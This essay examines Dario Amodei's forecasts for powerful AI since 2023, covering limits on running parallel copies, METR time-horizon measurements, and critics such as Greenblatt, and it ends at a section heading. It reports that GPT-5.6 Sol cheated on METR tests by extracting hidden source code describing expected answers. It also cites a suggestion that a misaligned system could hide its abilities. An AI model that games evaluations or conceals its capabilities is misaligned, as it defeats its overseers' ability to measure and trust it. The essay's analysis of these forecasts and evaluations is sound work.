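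Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, thinks the similarity of today's models is a severe limitation. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects the problem to shrink because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains, and developers might eventually make teams of AI more varied than human ones. Amodei allows for something similar, writing that groups of copies could be specially trained for particular tasks.

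Variety would not solve everything, because some work can't be divided. If a share s of a project has to happen in sequence, and n copies split the rest perfectly, the project finishes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

With s at 5%, a million copies finish the project at most 20 times faster than one copy would, and a thousand copies get almost all of that gain. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers will double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

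Faster copies speed up sequential thinking, which extra copies can't do, but they don't shorten waiting. Suppose a researcher's eight-hour day consists of six hours of thinking and two hours of waiting for a simulation. A copy that thinks a hundred times faster does the thinking in under four minutes but still waits two hours, so it finishes the day's work just under four times as fast. Ordinary software can also slow a copy down. 01.me puts agents that operate normal desktop programs at no more than human speed, since they must wait for each screen. Amodei's definition allows for such delays, so they would not make his figure of "10 to 100 times human speed" wrong. But that figure describes thinking, and finished work would often speed up by less.

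These limits matter much less when the tasks are separate. A million copies could prepare a million customers' tax returns without communicating, and twice as many copies could prepare twice as many. Research is different because, as Trammell points out, making the same discovery twice is worth no more than making it once.

Copies also have advantages that no human country has. They can start with the same knowledge, without years of education or training, and can share code and records of experiments. They presumably won't leave to found a rival company. Trammell thinks the switch from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. He thinks this number is still limited at any given time, and that raising the limit requires better tools for dividing up work and combining the results. He cites Anthropic's "agent teams", which coordinate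 several AI agents on one project, as an early example.

Nobody has measured this limit well. Trammell writes that the question "has barely been studied", and proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, for a fixed period. This would show the group size at which extra agents start mostly repeating one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise it. Millions is a reasonable estimate of how many copies the hardware could run, but until someone runs such a test on a large scale, there will be little evidence about how much the last million would add to a single research project.

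## The dates and odds Amodei has given since 2023

Amodei gives separate dates for the hardware and the AI. In late 2024 he told the podcast host Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that within two to three years clusters would be large enough to run millions of copies "whether we have these super powerful AIs or not". He said only that the world was running out of "truly compelling reasons" why the AI would not arrive in the next few years. He still gives about 2027 for the hardware, but his dates for the AI and his confidence in them have changed.

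In August 2023 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei when AI would be "kind of human level". Amodei chose a fairly low threshold, a model that seems like a generally well-educated person to someone who talks to it for an hour. He warned that such a model might not be able to take over most AI research or change how the economy works, and that AI could reach those thresholds at various times afterwards.

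Since October 2024, Amodei has mostly given dates for powerful AI, or for something he describes in nearly the same words. In January 2025, he estimated when AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would arrive in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay about a Chinese AI company. He gave the Wall Street Journal another estimate at Davos that month. Anthropic gave one in February, in a statement on the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and companies in Paris.

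Amodei returned to the subject in his January 2026 essay and in a second interview with Patel that February, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In June he gave a further estimate in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which argues for new laws. His autumn essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier* and its November sequel, call for slower development.

Where he gave a number of months or years, the windows below count from the month of the statement.

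| Date | Wording | Window | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 (interview) | "I think that could happen in two or three years" | August 2025 to August 2026 | Possible, and only for the hour-long conversation |
| October 2024 (essay) | "could come as early as 2026", but there are "ways it could take much longer" | 2026 onwards, with no end | Possible |
| January 2025 (interview) | "relatively confident that in the next 2-3 years" | By January 2027 to January 2028 | Fairly confident |
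| January 2025 (essay) | "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" | January 2026 to December 2027 | Likely |
| February 2025 (Paris statement) | "Possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)" | 2026 or 2027, and 2030 at the latest | Possible by 2027, almost certain by 2030 |
| March 2025 (blog post) | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | About October 2026 to April 2027 | Expected |
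| March 2025 (submission) | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Late 2026 onwards, with no end | Possible |
| January 2026 (essay) | "as little as 1–2 years away" | January 2027 to January 2028 | "Decent chance", rising to "very strong" in the next few years |
| February 2026 (interview) | "more like one to two, maybe more like one to three" | February 2027 to February 2028 or 2029 | "50/50", and at least 90% within ten years |
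| June 2026 (essay) | "a year or two longer" | June 2027 to June 2028 | Likely, if the scaling laws continue |
| September 2026 (essay) | "in 6–12 months" | March to September 2027 | Possible, and only for a swarm of AI agents able to take over the internet |
| November 2026 (essay) | "AI is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain" | The present | A description rather than a forecast |

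The strength of his wording changed from week to week in early 2025. TweakTown's *AI could surpass 'almost all humans at almost everything'* quoted him as "relatively confident" in a timeline of two to three years. According to The Express Tribune (2025), he also told the Journal that he did not know "if it'll be 2027" and that it could plausibly take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer". In his DeepSeek essay he gave 2026–2027 as the most likely period, and in the Paris statement he gave it as a possibility. These differences probably don't reflect changes of mind, because people speak more loosely in interviews than in official statements, and a single phrase from either is a poor guide to what they believe.

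In October 2024, The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* took Amodei's use of both "as early as 2026" and "much longer" as an admission that he had no clear timeline. That was a fair reading of his essay, but Anthropic published a clearer timeline five months later.

### Three versions of one forecast

In March 2025, Anthropic published its formal advice to the White House and a blog post announcing it. In an article for Redwood Research, Greenblatt compared the dates forecast in these two documents with those in the 2024 essay, and found that the blog post made the strongest forecast of the three.

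In the blog post, Anthropic cited *Machines of Loving Grace* for its statement that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei had been less definite there, giving 2026 as the earliest date and no latest date. Anthropic stayed closer to his estimate in the formal submission, where it wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027.

Whether a forecast counts as mistaken depends on its wording. If powerful AI arrived in mid-2028, Amodei's 2024 sentence would not be wrong, because "as early as" sets no deadline. The same is true of "as soon as" in the submission. The forecast in the blog post would be off by more than a year.

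Anthropic's statement about 2027 was cautious in the submission to the government, while the one about early 2027 in the blog post was confident. But Anthropic also wrote in the submission that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt thought this implied a probability of perhaps 80%.

The stronger version became Anthropic's position. Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held something like that view. When Patel raised the date in February 2026, Amodei did not correct it. He recalled writing in 2024 that powerful AI would come "in 2026, maybe 2027", called this a hunch, and said he would not be surprised to be off by a year or two.

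A month earlier, in his January essay, Amodei had paraphrased the same sentence differently, introducing the estimate of one to two years with the words "As I wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace*". In October 2024, 2026 was roughly one to two years away. Fifteen months later, in January 2026, the same estimate extended to January 2028.

### The odds in numbers

Greenblatt had to guess the probability behind Anthropic's 2025 forecast. He read "we expect" as more than 50% and "could" as more than 25%, so he assumed about 50%. Amodei gave his own numbers in February 2026, after Patel asked why he thought powerful AI was one year away and not ten.

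Amodei put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%. He attributed half of the remaining 10% to shocks that could delay everything for a decade, such as turmoil at several AI companies or an invasion of Taiwan that destroys its chip factories. He attributed the other half to uncertainty about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. Later in the conversation, he gave the ten-year figure as "99%, 95%".

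He gave much lower odds for the near term, describing one to two years, or perhaps one to three, as a hunch and "more like a 50/50 thing". If he meant an even chance of arrival by the end of that period, his median date was between February 2028 and February 2029. Many people who read "1–2 years away" in the January essay would have guessed an earlier date.

A simple model shows whether the short-term and long-term odds are consistent. Assume that in each year before powerful AI arrives, it has the same chance of arriving. If it has a 50% chance of arriving within h years, its chance of arriving within t years is

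1 − 0.5^(t/h).

| Even odds at | Within 2 years | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | 65% | 82% | 97% |
| 3 years | 37% | 50% | 69% | 90% |

If the chance were the same every year, a 50% chance within three years would imply Amodei's 90% within ten, and a 50% chance within two years would imply a ten-year figure within his "99%, 95%". The corresponding five-year chances, 69% and 82%, are a reasonable translation of the January essay's "very strong chance" for "the next few" years. His statements from the two months therefore fit together well, even though he gave the first in words and the second off the cuff. The real chance would vary from year to year. He expects progress to accelerate, which would raise it in the early years, and a lasting obstacle such as the hard-to-check tasks would lower it in the later ones.

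The odds are harder to reconcile with the January essay's disclaimer of any "certainty or even likelihood". Amodei was explaining why his concerns might prove moot, and his first reason was that AI might not advance "anywhere near as fast as I imagine", so the disclaimer covers the date as well as the dangers. Yet in a footnote to the same passage, he wrote that he had gained "increasing confidence" that AI would surpass people across the board.

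He may have intended the disclaimer mainly for the dangers and worded it too broadly. He also introduced the odds as an assumption for the rest of the essay, based on an "intuition", and wrote that the question of timing deserved its own essay. These are good reasons not to treat the odds as the output of a careful model, but they don't excuse a failed forecast, because the essay's urgency depends on the forecast.

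### Has the date slipped?

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away. Five months later, in June, he wrote that it was likely if the scaling laws continued for "a year or two longer", so the estimated wait had not shortened. The movement in his forecasts is easier to judge over a longer period, using the earliest date and the midpoint of each window.

| Statement | Earliest date | Midpoint | Months from statement to midpoint |
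|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 (essay) | January 2026 | None | None |
| January 2025 (essay) | January 2026 | January 2027 | 24 |
| March 2025 (blog post) | October 2026 | January 2027 | 22 |
| January 2026 (essay) | January 2027 | July 2027 | 18 |
| June 2026 (essay) | June 2027 | December 2027 | 18 |

Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI moved back by 17 months between October 2024 and June 2026, a period of 20 months. The midpoint of his forecast moved back by 11 months in the 17 months after January 2025. Because the midpoint slipped by less than the time that passed, it was six months closer to the present in June 2026 than at the start of 2025. The gap narrowed entirely before January 2026.

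An honest forecast slips somewhat as time passes without the event, even if progress is exactly as expected. Suppose that in January 2025 someone thought powerful AI equally likely to arrive in any month of 2026 or 2027. If it had not arrived by the end of June 2026, they would have to rule out the first six months, and the midpoint of their forecast would move three months, from the start of January 2027 to the start of April. Amodei's date moved by 11 months, so the passing of time accounts for only about a quarter of the shift. Rounding could account for some of the rest, because "a year or two" is too rough to show a change of a few months.

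Amodei's January and June 2026 forecasts don't show that his opinion changed, because they differ in both the odds and the date. In January he gave a "decent chance" of arrival by January 2028, and in June he called arrival by about June 2028 "likely" if the scaling laws held. He could have made both statements without changing his mind, since an event is always at least as likely to happen by a later date as by an earlier one.

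Some forecast dates should also move later every year. If powerful AI depended on a breakthrough with a 30% chance of happening in any year, the expected wait would be the same every January until it happened. Amodei can't use this to justify moving his dates, because he expects powerful AI to come from a smooth trend. If the trend is on schedule, the expected wait should shrink by a month each month. He told Patel that the exponential had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there", but an error of that size is as long as the whole forecast.

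A forecast with a rolling window is hard to refute if each new statement replaces the previous one, because the deadline is always a year or two ahead. Keeping the old deadlines avoids this problem. If powerful AI does not exist in January 2029, Anthropic will have been wrong when it told the government that the technology would be built during this administration. If it does not exist at the end of 2030, "almost certainly" in the Paris statement will have been badly wrong, regardless of any later estimate.

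Greenblatt complained in late 2025 that Anthropic had offered no intermediate predictions for the start of 2026 except one about code. He built a schedule by working backwards from powerful AI in March 2027, and it required AI to take over virtually all research engineering by December 2026. In the February interview, Amodei said that, barring disasters, he expected AI to do software engineering from end to end in one or two years, and he saw a "good chance" that models would learn on the job within the same period. These forecasts could serve as checkpoints, but they don't allow much of an early check, since both periods end in February 2028, a month after the window in his January essay.

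He also told Patel that the arrival of such a system would be obvious to the two of them and to everyone in Washington, and that it clearly did not exist yet. This makes it hard to claim later that powerful AI had arrived without anyone noticing. The blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* suggests that such a system could go unnoticed if a company kept it secret, or if it were capable and misaligned enough to hide its own abilities.

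In 2023 Amodei said a slowdown for safety reasons was the main thing that could make his estimate wrong. In September 2026 he proposed such a slowdown, arguing that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger. If governments and companies adopt his plan and powerful AI arrives in 2029, he could reasonably attribute some of the delay to the plan. But he would need evidence that companies across the industry had slowed development, because a pause by Anthropic alone would not stop its competitors.

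In the same essay he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. If he is right, the dates he gave in June should move earlier, and repeating "one to two years" in 2027 would be much harder to defend than it was in 2026.

### Two predictions that have come due

Amodei's 2023 prediction was for some time between August 2025 and August 2026. Patel, who had heard the original prediction, told Amodei in February 2026, "You were right." He was also disappointed, because he had expected a system that could pass for an educated person to automate large parts of white-collar work.

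In a 2023 interview, Amodei warned Patel that a model could be better than the average person at every task and still add little to AI research, where it would have to speed up the work of the thousand best experts. He also expected "mysterious frictions" when companies tried to fit a chatbot into their work. He got both the date and the limits about right on the narrow question he asked himself.

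The success deserves only moderate weight. Amodei didn't specify what would count as passing or who would judge it, and he said only that such a model "could" exist in two or three years. Patel retold this as a prediction that people "should expect" one, which is a stronger claim. The threshold was also far below powerful AI. When Amodei listed harder thresholds in 2023, including AI taking over research from humans, he suspected that they would "all come within a few years". That part of the forecast is still open, and it is much more similar to his January 2026 forecast.

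Amodei's prediction about code had a shorter deadline. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months", or between June and September 2025. He added that within twelve months "we may be in a world where" AI writes essentially all the code.

In Redwood Research's November 2025 article, Greenblatt judged that the 90% prediction had not come true, though he called the situation somewhat complicated. He thought AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's staff added to its permanent codebase, and a larger share of small single-use scripts. By the end of January 2026, Axios reported that AI did 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. If both accounts are correct, Anthropic reached 90% between eight and ten months after the prediction, at least two months late.

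Amodei says the prediction came true on time. "That happened, at least at some places", he told Patel, citing Anthropic and many people who used its models. He said he had made it "eight or nine months ago", but the remark Greenblatt quotes was then about eleven months old. Counting from the later date would move the deadline to about the end of 2025, which makes his claim easier to accept.

They also disagree about whose code he meant. He did not limit the original statement to Anthropic, and the phrase "a world where" suggests a much wider scope. If so, the prediction had almost certainly failed by September 2025. Even in June 2026, fifteen months after the prediction, Amodei wrote only that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies". Those companies adopt coding tools earlier than almost anyone else, so the share elsewhere was presumably lower.

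The twelve-month prediction came due in March 2026. The word "may" commits Amodei to very little, but even at the companies where AI does the most programming, it was writing "most of the code" in June, well short of "essentially all" of it. The prediction had come true for some individuals by February 2026, when Amodei said that Anthropic had engineers who wrote no code at all.

Amodei complains that people took his prediction to mean that companies would soon need 90% fewer software engineers. He described a series of milestones to Patel: AI writes 90% of the code, then 100%, then does 90% of everything an engineer does, then 100% of that, and later still, demand for engineers falls by 90%. He called the first milestone "a very weak criterion", though he does expect the fall in demand eventually.

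Patel and Greenblatt agree with Amodei that the share of code AI writes is a poor measure. Patel pointed out that compilers, which translate programmers' instructions into a form computers can run, already write all of the final code in one sense, and that this share can't be used to judge how productive programmers are. Greenblatt cited Anthropic employees who reported that Claude sped up their work by only 20% to 40% when it was already writing much of their code. So a prediction that seemed to mean the end of programming as a profession could nearly come true at Anthropic while its engineers worked less than 1.5 times as fast as before.

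## The argument from steady improvement

Amodei has two arguments for an early date. One concerns AI that helps to build its successors. The other would hold even if AI gave its developers no help at all: AI has improved steadily for about ten years, and if it keeps improving it will soon overtake people. He makes this case in two paragraphs of the January essay, and it has four steps:

1. When developers add computing power and training tasks, AI improves predictably. This is a measurement, at least for the skills that researchers have tracked.
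2. The improvement covers "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". This is also a measurement, but it leaves out any skill that nobody has a test for.
3. The improvement will continue at something like its present rate. This is an extrapolation, and Amodei says openly that it might fail.
4. At that rate, AI is only a few years from beating people at nearly everything. This is an extrapolation too, and an easy one to miss because he attaches the words "cannot possibly" to it.

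The last step requires an estimate of how far today's models are from the best people, in the same units as the trend, and scaling laws don't provide one. Amodei relies instead on how far AI has come, writing that three years earlier it was "barely capable of writing a single line of code". That overstates the change, since by January 2023 GitHub had been selling Copilot, an AI tool that completes programmers' code, for more than six months. Amodei told Patel that models had gone from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student and were beginning to do PhD-level and professional work, and that they were further ahead in coding.

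Nobody knows whether the step from high school to college is larger or smaller than the step from a PhD to a Nobel Prize. The August 2026 post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a claim that AI is improving "exponentially" needs a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of ability, as one degree Celsius always means the same amount of heat. No benchmark has that property, and a small rise in a score can reflect a huge gain in ability or a trivial one. So a smooth curve on a chart is weak evidence about how many years remain, unless its units measure something outside the chart.

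### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei's confidence that progress will continue goes back to "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he wrote in 2017. He argued that progress depends heavily on a few ingredients and very little on clever new techniques. He told Patel he thinks he listed seven: computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can "scale to the moon", and two technical conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable as the network grows.

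An objective is whatever the training process rewards. Predicting the next token is one, because a model can always get a little better at it. Reaching a goal in reinforcement learning is another, whether the goal is a correct proof or an answer that people like. The hypothesis was not specific to language models, and when Amodei wrote it, researchers were also scaling up systems that played Go and video games.

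If the hypothesis is right, powerful AI needs no new invention. Companies only have to build data centres and assemble training tasks, and they can plan both. If powerful AI also needs an eighth ingredient that the hypothesis leaves out, its arrival date depends on when somebody finds that ingredient, which no curve of past improvement can predict.

Patel objected that the evidence had become thinner. The public could once see loss falling across many orders of magnitude of computing power, but there is no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning. Amodei replied that it scales in the same way as the first stage of training, known as pretraining. Other companies had published results in which a model's score on mathematics contests was "log-linear" in the length of training, and he said Anthropic saw the same on a wide variety of tasks. Log-linear means that

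S = a + b × log₁₀(C)

where S is the score, C is the amount of training, and a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in training adds b points. If b were 15, raising a score from 40% to 85% would take a thousand times as much training. Progress of this kind is predictable but expensive, and it looks steady on a calendar only while developers keep multiplying the computing power they spend.

AI companies could multiply their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly at first because it started as a small part of their training budgets. A company that spends 1% of its training budget on it can increase that fiftyfold by moving to an even split. After that, the spending can grow only as fast as the whole budget. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post from early 2026, used this reasoning to predict a slowdown. It put growth in the length of tasks AI could do at about tenfold a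 year, up from threefold before 2024, and expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown would hardly affect Amodei's odds over ten years, but his forecast of one or two years depends on the recent pace continuing.

He also expects reinforcement learning to become more general as its tasks become more varied, based on what he saw in pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the internet, began to handle things that weren't in its training data. Amodei remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a crude form of statistical regression that nobody had trained it to do. He thinks reinforcement learning is now broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. The analogy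 is plausible, but AI companies hold most of the evidence for it privately.

### From predicting text to doing a job

The 2020 scaling laws predict a model's loss, but predicting employment from loss requires several more assumptions. Lower loss has to lead to better benchmark scores, better scores have to carry over to real tasks, and success on separate tasks has to add up to a whole job. Ability can jump or stall while loss falls smoothly, because loss is an average over every token. Most tokens are easy to predict, such as the second half of a common phrase, and the few that decide whether a proof is correct barely affect the average.

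Benchmarks come closer to measuring ability, and they show broad improvement. Epoch AI combines many of them into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The leading models are strong in both mathematics and software engineering, though not equally. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

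A high index score doesn't mean that a model can do a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A test at a single date can't show how quickly models are approaching that standard, but it does show that these six still fell short of it in November 2026.

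### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is meant to measure the trend in meaningful units. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed it because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

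METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, at h × 0.25^(1/b).

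METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Success rates vary among tasks of similar length, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance on every four-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

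Amodei cites a figure of about four hours for Claude Opus 4.5, rounded down from METR's estimate of 4 hours 50 minutes. David Rein, one of the METR researchers who developed the measure, discusses that estimate in an AXRP podcast episode, *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Such estimates are rough. In March 2026, METR (2026) listed the main sources of error. It had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the choice of tasks alone often left an uncertainty of a factor of two in each direction. For recent models, fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

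The errors grew as the models improved. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Cheating also became a problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it counted the model's attempts to exploit the tests. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. By September, METR (2026) was using five other tests to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

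### From four hours to a month

A time horizon allows a rough calculation of when AI could do a month of human work. A full-time working month is about 167 hours. The number of doublings needed to get there from a horizon of h hours is

log₂(167 / h)

which is about 5.4 for a horizon of four hours. METR's original estimate was that horizons double every seven months, while its more recent measurements suggest about four. The table counts from each model's release.

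| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025, 4 hours | 5.4 | September 2027 | January 2029 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026, 12 hours | 3.8 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| Opus 4.6, low end of range, 5.3 hours | 5.0 | October 2027 | End of 2028 |
| Opus 4.6, high end of range, 66 hours | 1.3 | July 2026 | November 2026 |

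If the horizon Amodei cited grows at the faster rate, it will reach one month inside his window, which closes in January 2028. At the slower rate, it will get there a year after the window closes. Starting from the Opus 4.6 measurement instead brings the dates forward by four to nine months, but the uncertainty in that measurement is larger than the improvement. The high end of its range would mean that AI could already do month-long benchmark tasks half the time.

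The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If the human times were all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates in the table by five to eight months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used more capable people on the harder tasks, which could bias the growth rate.

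Some doublings of the time horizon may also be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend may have overstated early progress as a result. This can't explain the growth since GPT-5, whose horizon was already above two hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, Fithian found a nearly straight-line relationship between task length and difficulty.

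A month-long horizon is also a much lower standard than powerful AI because it requires success only half the time and covers mostly software. In his November 2025 Redwood Research article, Greenblatt projected a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours for the same date. That gap is 2.4 doublings, so requiring 80% reliability would add 10 to 17 months to the table's dates, or considerably less if METR's alternative curves are right.

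Other kinds of work could take longer. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is a hundredth of software's is 6.6 doublings behind, which is more than two years at the faster rate and nearly four at the slower one.

### Greenblatt's objections

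Greenblatt used the same trend to argue against Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, to which he gave a probability of about 6%. By his calculation, a horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026 would leave AI far from automating research engineering and even further from powerful AI.

He also thought the benchmark made AI look better than it was. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score, while real engineering depends on context and unwritten standards. METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and found that AI did substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Greenblatt guessed that a model's horizon on engineering tasks inside an AI company was about half its horizon on METR's tasks.

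Finally, he expected the long tail of missing skills to delay the full automation of engineering, which would require AI to outperform the best engineers, not just the good ones METR hires. He thought powerful AI might take another one to four years after that.

Greenblatt considered several reasons why progress might beat the trend:

- Companies might finally learn to scale reinforcement learning well. He had already looked for this in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically, but much larger training runs had produced no very large jump.
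- The trend might be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last. He replied that this would have to take effect almost fully within the next two doublings, which would be a sharp break from a simple curve that fitted the past well.
- A breakthrough might change everything. He thought breakthroughs large enough to break the trend came about once a decade, and that the trend already included smaller ones.
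- AI might speed up its own development. He expected a large effect only at a higher level of ability.

He had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trend altogether. They pointed out that AI could barely work as a software agent eighteen months earlier, and that companies had not yet tried hard to make it good at long tasks. He accepted that the measure was too new to trust very much, and this made him less certain that progress would be slow in 2026.

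Greenblatt's trend figure of 16 hours was probably too low. Cotra, who works at METR, made a similar forecast in January 2026, with a median of 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March she thought her software forecasts were "much too conservative", because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours with ten months to go. Starting from 12 hours in February, a seven-month doubling time gives about 35 hours at the end of December, and a four-month doubling time gives nearly 80. Greenblatt's figure fits only if the true figure for Opus 4.6 was near the bottom of its range and growth then returned to the seven-month rate.

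AI itself may be part of the reason. METR found that Anthropic progressed about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the year before, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. If so, the trend's recent speed is not independent evidence for Amodei's two arguments. Without help from AI, the slower column of the table might have been the better guide.

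Greenblatt's second objection has held up much better. In November 2026 OpenAI published data on how its own researchers use AI agents. The agents finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Greenblatt had expected AI to succeed at more than half of tasks that take about a day by the end of 2026. On this evidence he was, if anything, too optimistic about real work, although he was too pessimistic about the benchmark.

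Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the OpenAI data and similar data from Google to estimate 80% horizons for real work. He compared them with a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026, extrapolated from Epoch AI's index, not measured by METR. The benchmark horizon was 133 times his central figure for OpenAI and 177 times his figure for Google, which implies real-work horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Comparing the same models reduced the ratios to 33 and 41, still far from Greenblatt's factor of two.

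Twelve minutes is 9.7 doublings short of a working month. Even at four months per doubling, reaching a month would take until about the end of 2029, and Naam thinks real-work horizons are growing much more slowly than that. There are good reasons to discount his figures. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, some requests may be impossible for anyone, and Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be ahead. OpenAI also described its agents more favourably in September. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, an agent can manage some tasks of that length and still fail at many shorter ones. The argument from steady improvement concerns jobs, so data from real work should count for more than a benchmark,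 and these data favour a later date than Amodei's.

### Work that is hard to check

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, but some work, such as choosing a research direction, may be impossible to score for years. Amodei told Patel that such tasks were his one "fundamental uncertainty".

People become good at both kinds of task, so Patel thought that if Amodei expected AI to improve mainly where a program could check the answer, he might not believe it was learning in a general way. Amodei disagreed. He said Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization" from checkable tasks to others, so he was almost sure the problem would go away. If he was wrong, he expected AI to master everything checkable and only some of the rest.

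Evidence from 2026 shows a clear difference between how models perform on verifiable tasks and on tasks that call for judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker at judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

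These results show a weakness in late 2026, but they don't show whether it is shrinking. A score of zero could come from designs that were hopeless or from designs that narrowly missed. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up on skills that are harder to check. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, a test that gave models no external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

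The difference in speed would matter even if Amodei is right that skills generalise. Suppose coding and judgement both had a four-hour horizon in November 2025, and the coding horizon doubled every four months while the judgement horizon doubled every seven. Judgement would then reach a horizon of one working month 16 months after coding did, which would be outside Amodei's forecast window.

AI agents also fail at some work whose results can be checked. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs the company's models. Engineers can test whether such software gives the right output and how fast it is, so difficulty checking results is not the only obstacle. Some of what remains may be the long list of missing skills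 that Greenblatt described.

### Learning on the job

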